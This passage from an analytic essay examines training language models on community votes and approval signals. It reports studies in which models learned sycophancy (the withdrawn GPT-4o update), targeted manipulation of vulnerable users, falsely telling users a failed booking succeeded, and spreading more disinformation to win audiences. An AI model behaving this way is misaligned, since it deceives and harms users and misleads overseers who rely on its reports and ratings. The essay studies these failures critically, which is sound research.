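*CommunityBench* also gives models a description of each community, based on its most upvoted posts. The models then have to pick the reply the community liked best from several options, four on average. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, answered 40.3% of the 12,149 questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for small communities, which are the least likely to have their own training data.

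This test has no human score, so it isn't clear how much better a model could do. In Chen, He and colleagues' *Steer-Bench* (2025), which uses different questions about subreddits, human experts were right 81% of the time and the best models about 65%. Those questions may be easier, and newer models have overtaken the ones used in both tests.

CommunityBench also tests how well models predict the way approval divides among the replies, but the correct answers are estimates. Reddit gives a percentage of upvotes for a post but only a net score for each comment, so the researchers use the post's percentage to estimate the comment's upvotes and downvotes. Before statistical smoothing, a comment with a score of 8 would be assigned 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes if its post had 75% upvotes, but 24 and 16 if the post had 60%. These estimates can be wrong because readers who mostly approve of a question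 may still be divided over one of the answers.

In another of the benchmark's tasks, a model can seem to understand a community's preferences without using them. Given a question, several replies and each reply's share of approval, GPT-4o identified the right subreddit 84% of the time. Without the approval shares, its accuracy was 92% as high, presumably because it could identify the subreddit from the topic and vocabulary.

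The researchers also trained a small model on the CommunityBench data and tested it on a different task, predicting individuals' answers to social surveys. It did better than a model given only each person's demographic details. A model can therefore learn something useful about people from votes, even if it doesn't learn exactly what each community prefers.

### Learning from what a community accepts

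Many communities have no usable preference pairs. Gerard and Volkova's density-guided response optimisation instead scores a reply by how close it is to replies the community has accepted in similar contexts. "Accepted" here loosely means that a reply attracted upvotes, likes, reposts or further discussion.

The method uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. For a new question, it finds the 150 most similar earlier contexts and takes the replies people posted there. The new reply's density is its average closeness to those replies:

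density(x) = (1/k) × Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the new reply's embedding, xⱼ is the embedding of one of the k earlier replies, and ‖x − xⱼ‖ is the distance between them. The constant σ sets how quickly an earlier reply's contribution to the density falls with distance. Suppose there are only three earlier replies. If a new reply is at distances of 1, 1 and 2 from them, measured in units of σ, its density is (0.61 + 0.61 + 0.14)/3, or about 0.45. A second new reply at distances of 2, 2 and 3 has a density of about 0.09. The program labels the first new reply as preferred, and DPO can learn from the pair as if people had voted on it.

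Gerard and Volkova checked the method on seven subreddits from the Stanford dataset, where they could compare density with actual votes. The table shows how often each method picked the higher-scoring reply. The whole-subreddit version measures closeness to a random sample of 1,000 replies instead of replies from similar contexts.

| Subreddit | Density in similar contexts | Density in the whole subreddit | Stanford's model, trained on votes |
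|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 72% | 60% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 71% | 68% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 49% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 59% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 57% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 60% | 53% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 51% | 72% |

An accuracy of 57–72% without any vote labels is surprisingly good, given that the supervised model reached 65–80%. But because the pool of earlier replies contained both preferred and non-preferred replies, density measures how typical a reply is, not how close it is to what voters liked best. It is therefore evidence of a descriptive norm.

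The two kinds of norm evidently overlap in these subreddits, perhaps because typical replies at least answer the question. They needn't overlap on other forums. If most replies on a forum direct people to the search box, but the rare full answers get all the upvotes, density will favour the search-box replies.

Gerard and Volkova argue that density captures real community judgement because its accuracy tends to rise when one reply has a much larger share of the votes. They say this pattern wouldn't appear if density just favoured certain replies regardless of context. But it could appear if density and voters both favoured replies that stay on topic, because density would then do best where the difference between two replies was most obvious. A more direct test would be to build one pool from preferred replies and another from non-preferred ones. If both pools predicted votes equally well,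 density would be measuring only typicality.

The researchers then applied the method to communities with no preference labels: eating disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and Russian-language groups that document a war. Against plain fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a community's posts, the density-guided model won 53.8% of comparisons on the Reddit data, 57.6% on the forums, 56.9% on Twitter and 55.3% in the Russian groups. It won 72–81% against the original model without such training.

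Three language models judged these comparisons by how relevant a reply was and how authentic it sounded for the community. On a sample of 200, they agreed with the majority of three human experts 78% of the time. If their mistakes were random, the method would look slightly worse than it is, since a true win rate of 61% would appear as 56%. A larger problem is that the researchers define authenticity as consistency with a community's usual tone and style. The method trains a model to write typical replies, so it should do well on that criterion whether or not members want more replies like that.

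### When a community accepts what harms it

Eating disorder forums are an especially hard case for this kind of training. Suppose members of one forum often praise each other for skipping meals and nobody removes the posts. This praise will have a high density, while replies that gently suggest seeing a doctor may be rare and have a low density. The method would then train a model to praise skipped meals in the voice that members find most convincing. People who have recovered or left in distress no longer post, so their views would have little influence on the result.

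Gerard and Volkova warn against treating acceptance as endorsement and acknowledge that their method reproduces harmful norms along with harmless ones. Correcting this requires steps outside the method, such as filtering the data or adding safety rules. They advise consulting the people affected before using the method in mental health forums, and say that human supervision remains necessary where a community's norms are harmful.

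They still had reasons for choosing these forums. General-purpose models often write replies that members find inauthentic or harmful, and asking members to label distressing posts could hurt them. Clinical experts also helped prepare the data. But the experts who checked the judges assessed relevance and authenticity, and a relevant, authentic reply can still be dangerous. The win rates are therefore no evidence that the trained model is safer for members than the one it beat. Clinicians could test this by rating both models' replies for likely harm without knowing which model wrote them.

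One of the paper's examples shows that the method can also fail without any harmful norm. Someone in an eating disorder community was discussing whether it is safe to buy semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, from pharmacies that mix their own. Given two generated replies, the program ranked one explaining that keto is a low-carb diet that burns fat above one asking a confused question about the drug shortage. Neither reply resembled what members had written in similar discussions, so the difference in density was mostly noise, but the program still labelled one of them preferred.

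### How Reddit votes differ from paid judgements

Developers often mix votes with judgements from paid annotators, which assumes that both groups want roughly the same things. Movva, Milli and colleagues tested this on seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026). For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the differences between paired replies into a small number of recurring features. A language model then named the features, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

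In the Reddit data, replies that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance were 10 percentage points more likely to win. The advantage was 8 points for definitive answers and 7 for slang or informal language. Paid annotators often had the opposite tastes. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgements on chatbot conversations. Informality was the strongest disadvantage among the features compared in PRISM, where participants discussed contentious topics with 21 models. Reddit users also favoured replies that stressed harms and drawbacks, while annotators disliked them in the multilingual dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

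These differences may come partly from the replies themselves, since people wrote the jokes on Reddit and language models wrote most of the other replies. The voters' situation probably matters too. An annotator who chats with a model is judging an answer to her own question. Most people who vote on a Reddit reply never asked the question, so they lose nothing if the reply tells an entertaining story instead of explaining how to fix a bicycle. A chatbot trained on those votes would learn to please onlookers rather than help the person it is talking to.

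Movva and colleagues caution that a feature common in winning replies may not be why they win. A model can learn the feature anyway. If confident replies win on Reddit because experts tend to write them, a model may learn to sound confident without knowing any more. Training on approval can also encourage sycophancy, a different fault in which a model tells people what they want to hear.

Developers can sometimes remove an unwanted preference once they have found it. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 points, and users often chose toxic content over a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores hardly changed.

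The researchers had to use their own standard to judge this preference a mistake, because the votes didn't show that it was one. Few people would dispute that standard for most of the requests involved. It would be much harder to choose which accepted replies from an eating disorder forum a model shouldn't learn from, because members, moderators and clinicians may each choose differently.

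## What happens when people or models aim for approval

The fifth assumption is that high scores still reflect what a community values when people try to earn them. The usual reason to doubt this is Goodhart's law, best known in the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How much worse the measure gets depends on what else raises the score and how hard people try to raise it.

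### Choosing by score

A simple model treats every comment's score as a sum:

score = value + appeal

Value is how well the comment serves what members would endorse on reflection. Appeal is everything else that attracts votes, such as a good joke or lucky timing. Assume that the two are independent, that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that both average zero. The expected value of a comment with a score of p is then

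p × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of appeal)

If value and appeal vary equally, a comment that scores p points above average is expected to be p/2 points better than average. If appeal has four times the variance of value, the expected difference is p/5. A comment that scores 10 points above average is therefore probably better than average, but by only 5 points in the first case and 2 in the second.

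The table shows the average value of the highest-scoring reply in pools of increasing size. Value is measured in standard deviations from the mean, so a reply picked at random would average 0.

| Replies to choose from | Expected value of the winner, equal variances | Expected value of the winner, appeal with four times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

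In both columns, the winner keeps getting better as the pool grows, although its score overstates how good it is. On these assumptions, aiming for approval is inefficient but not harmful.

The assumptions may not hold once people aim for the score. If commenters discover which put-downs win votes, only some will use them, so appeal will vary more. If its variance rises to four times that of value, the expected value of a comment with a score of p could fall from p/2 to p/5, even if members want the same things as before. Value and appeal can also be negatively correlated, since careful answers tend to be long and full of qualifications, while witty ones are short. With the same variances and a correlation of −0.75, the expected value is −p/4, so higher-scoring comments would tend to be worse.

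Raising the score cutoff can also backfire if a few comments have enormous appeal. Suppose value and appeal each have a variance of 1, but one comment in 1,000 gets 20 extra points because a celebrity shares it. About 1.8% of comments score above 3, and their average value is about 1.7. Only 0.1% score above 10, and nearly all of those are the shared comments, whose average value is about 0, the same as the average for all comments.

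*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. A distribution has a heavy tail if very large numbers are rare but not vanishingly rare. Roughly, suppose appeal and value are independent. If appeal has a heavy tail and value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average value of the items above a threshold approaches the average for all items as the threshold rises. If appeal instead has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value of the items above the threshold keeps growing.

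The theorem's heavy-tail condition applies to appeal, not to the total score, so the few enormous scores that dominate Reddit's averages don't show that Reddit meets it. If a few comments are also vastly more valuable than the rest, choosing by score may still find them.

The theorem also requires appeal to be independent of value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, appeal varies widely among items of middling value and is zero for very good and very bad ones. Appeal averages zero at every level of value, and neither appeal nor value has a heavy tail, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling items.

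Something similar may happen with reward models. The ratings of two open models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the models' errors are too. Yet earlier experiments had found that training a language model too hard against a reward model eventually makes the language model's replies worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of value.

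### Learning to be outraged

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied whether people learn what to post from the likes they get. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about the confirmation hearings of Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee. The other half, who were less political on average, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, such as angrily blaming someone for a perceived wrong.

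When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. This estimate adjusts for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. Brady and colleagues note that a small effect can add up across a large network. But recent feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, so the effect probably doesn't keep compounding for each user.

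Since these data can't establish cause and effect, the researchers also ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, each with 120 participants. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose an outraged or a neutral political tweet to post, then saw how many likes it got. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and participants chose it more and more often. People can evidently learn from likes what an audience rewards. The experiment doesn't show how much people care about likes in ordinary life, because the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect as many as possible.

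Participants also adjusted to what seemed normal in their network. Before the first round, they scrolled through 12 real tweets that the researchers had chosen and presented as coming from that network. If three quarters of those tweets expressed outrage, participants usually began with a tweet that did too, and then learned less from the likes. On Twitter itself, users in ideologically extreme networks also responded less to feedback. Hiding likes might therefore change little in a community where outrage is already the norm.

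The study measured how people wrote, which can differ from how they felt. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were about what they had just tweeted, and found that readers inferred more outrage from the tweets than the writers reported. A community that rewards outrage may therefore seem angrier than its members are, and members who misjudge one another this way may keep the habit going.

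If votes shape what people post, a researcher should be careful about treating posts and votes as separate evidence. Suppose most comments on a forum are harsh and harsh comments score well. Members may be writing harshly only because it scores well, in which case the comments and the votes are not two independent signs of the same norm.

### When the score becomes the goal

Someone can chase likes while knowing that she really cares about something else. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how people lose sight of the difference. A person with rich or half-formed values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, often a number. She adopts that version as it stands, and it comes to dominate her decisions. In one example, two friends on holiday in Europe refuse to go to the opera because they wouldn't take enough steps there to meet their Fitbit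 goals.

Nguyen's *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* gives several reasons why likes are a poor substitute for people's own aims. Likes don't show how strongly readers feel, and they usually record a first impression, so a difficult idea that readers come to appreciate weeks later gets little credit. If everyone pursues likes, people who came to inform, persuade or make friends all end up with the same goal.

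Games have scores too, but players normally stop pursuing them when the game ends. Nguyen explores this contrast further in a 2026 book, *The Score*. According to the Tanner Humanities Center's *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, the book's central question is how scoring can make games joyful but public institutions and everyday work lifeless.

Surveys may not detect value capture. A forum member might sincerely say that she posts to help beginners, but judge each post's success by its score. Nguyen calls this "application capture". In more complete cases, members would endorse whatever scores well because the score has become their standard. Their votes and stated values would then agree, but this wouldn't show that the votes had measured their original values.

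How often this happens on forums is unclear. Much of Nguyen's evidence comes from other settings, particularly a study of US law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* ranked the schools, applicants often had to think about what kind of legal education they wanted. Afterwards, most seemed to assume they should want the highest-ranked school. Employers also pay attention to the rankings, so some applicants were being practical. Upvotes bring fewer practical benefits, so they may influence people less than a law school ranking does.

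### Does approval improve what people post?

Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about Reddit in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*. Like *The Language of Approval*, their study used 11 million posts from 2020. They matched users whose posts scored high with users who had similar records but whose posts scored low, then compared how each group's behaviour changed from the two weeks before the post to the two weeks after.

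| Outcome after a highly upvoted post | Change compared with matched authors | Effect size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of later posts | +57.1% | 0.14 |
| Posts per day | +2.2% | 0.04 |
| Removals per day | −2.6% | −0.02 |

New accounts showed larger changes in posting and removals, and their later posts were more similar to the post that had done well. Lambert and colleagues conclude that upvotes encourage people to write better posts and help newcomers learn a community's norms.

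The 57% increase is weak evidence of better posts because it measures the effect of votes using votes. If outrage is popular, an author who has learned to write more outraged posts would also count as having improved. The upvotes also may not have caused the increase. Someone who posts the first episode of a popular comic will probably do well with the second, whether or not the first score encouraged her. The matching and the before-and-after comparison remove stable differences between authors, but not a change that began with the successful post.

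Removals are a better test because moderators decide them, but the effect on removals is tiny, and moderators may be more lenient towards popular posts. Lambert and colleagues cite research that found signs of such leniency on Slashdot and other research that didn't find it on Reddit. They say they don't assume that upvoted posts are accurate or that moderators would want to encourage them.

Brady's and Lambert's results are compatible if people learn to produce whatever their audience rewards, which may be outrage on political Twitter but clear photographs and helpful answers on a well-run hobby forum. Brady and colleagues measured outrage, while Lambert and colleagues measured votes and rule-breaking, so a Reddit user could become angrier and still count as improved in Lambert's study. Running an outrage classifier on the Reddit users' later posts would show whether this happened. If outrage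 rose only in subreddits where it had earned votes, the two results would be consistent.

### Models that please their users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

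The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings.

OpenAI's tests failed partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model, and their ratings and usage looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. If a model learns to get thumbs-up by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-up will make the flattery look like an improvement.

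*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how flattery affects the people who receive it. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who got a flattering chatbot became about 1 point more convinced that they were right than those who got a less flattering one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, they rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher and trusted it more.

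Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. But a second experiment, with 804 people, used hypothetical conflicts based on cases where Reddit users had blamed the person asking for advice. Participants rated that person's behaviour about 2 points more favourably after reading a flattering reply. They again rated the flattering replies 9% higher.

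### Finding the users who reward bad advice

A model can also learn which users to flatter. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging this, and those users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on it. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

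Suppose encouragement raises approval from 50% to 90% among the vulnerable 2%, but lowers it from 80% to 30% among the rest. Training for approval would then teach a model to encourage only the vulnerable group, even though it is so small.

| Whom the chatbot encourages | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.2% |
| Nobody | 79.4% |
| Only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

Training favours the last policy, and a developer who watches only overall approval will see a small improvement. Standard tests may not reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model did no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

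The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such advice. It does show that a model can learn during training to identify users who would, even if they are rare.

### Models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to please a group, which is closer to how forum votes work. Small Qwen and Llama models wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated readers with different personalities chose between the two versions, and the models learned from the majority's choice. In the more successful of two training methods, the models also learned to predict the readers' reasons. The table shows the share of messages with each fault before and after training with that method.

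| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

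Nine of the ten rates rose, mostly by a small amount. El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which means the share of Qwen's social media posts containing it rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the same setting, Llama became more popular with the readers while its disinformation fell, so a model can win an audience without spreading more falsehoods.

The simulated readers were somewhat realistic, at least in judging sales pitches. In 925 comparisons, real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's 56.2% of the time.

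### Community votes and individual ratings

Someone who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up is partly judging how the chatbot treated her, whereas forum voters are often judging how someone treated somebody else. On r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the poster, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Forum voters have less reason to spare the poster's feelings, and they may enjoy a harsh verdict.

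The GPT-4o case and Cheng's experiments are therefore poor guides to what a model would learn from community votes. Such a model might flatter individuals less and scold them more. But it could still flatter the community by praising its opinions or attacking its rivals, as people do when they tell r/Dogs that dogs are the best pets. El and Zou's results are more relevant because their models had to please a majority. Forum voters often can't check confident claims, so attractive but false ones can win votes.

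Williams's finding applies only partly to forum votes. A model can tailor its answer to one user because the conversation reveals things about her. Williams and colleagues point out that this is harder with paid annotators, because the model usually has no information about the particular person who will judge its answer. It also has no information about most forum voters, but it can adapt to a forum as a whole if its input identifies the forum. It might learn to praise skipped meals on an eating disorder forum and give sound advice everywhere else, and a test that averages over hundreds of forums could easily miss this.

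### What could help

The simplest remedy is to use approval as evidence without making it the goal. A developer could use votes to find promising replies, then choose among them by another standard, such as members' considered ratings. In the model with equal variances, suppose these ratings also equal value plus an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent of appeal, choosing from 100 replies by the sum of votes and ratings raises the winner's expected value from 1.8 with votes alone to 2.0, but the ratings add nothing if their errors come from the same appeal that affects the votes.

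After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. Nguyen similarly suggests that individuals can use a score as a rule of thumb if they regularly ask whether it still serves their real aims, and change or drop it if it doesn't. This is harder on a social media site, where users can ignore the scoring system but can't change it.

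Another remedy is to push less hard for approval. In the celebrity example, choosing comments that score above 3 works much better than choosing those that score above 10. Developers training a language model often discourage large changes by penalising its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much its probabilities have changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model would write a certain useless reply once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 5,000 points. Writing it once in a thousand times adds about 5 points to the average reward but only about 0.006 to the KL divergence, so the penalty is tiny.

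Capping rewards at 10 points would reduce that gain from 5 points to 0.01. But a cap also hides real differences between replies that would score above it. Even limited training isn't necessarily safe, since Williams's models learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety examples to the training data, but this helped little even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes had side effects. In one setting, a chatbot's attempts to book tickets failed without the user seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

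Developers can also ask for people's opinions later. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help when users eventually discover a mistake, such as a ticket that doesn't exist. It will help less when a bad answer also changes how they judge it. Someone a chatbot persuaded not to apologise may still be pleased with the advice a month later, so it would be useful to ask the other person in the conflict too. On the bicycle-lock forum, a researcher could ask the newcomers who received blunt replies, including those who have since left, whether the advice helped.
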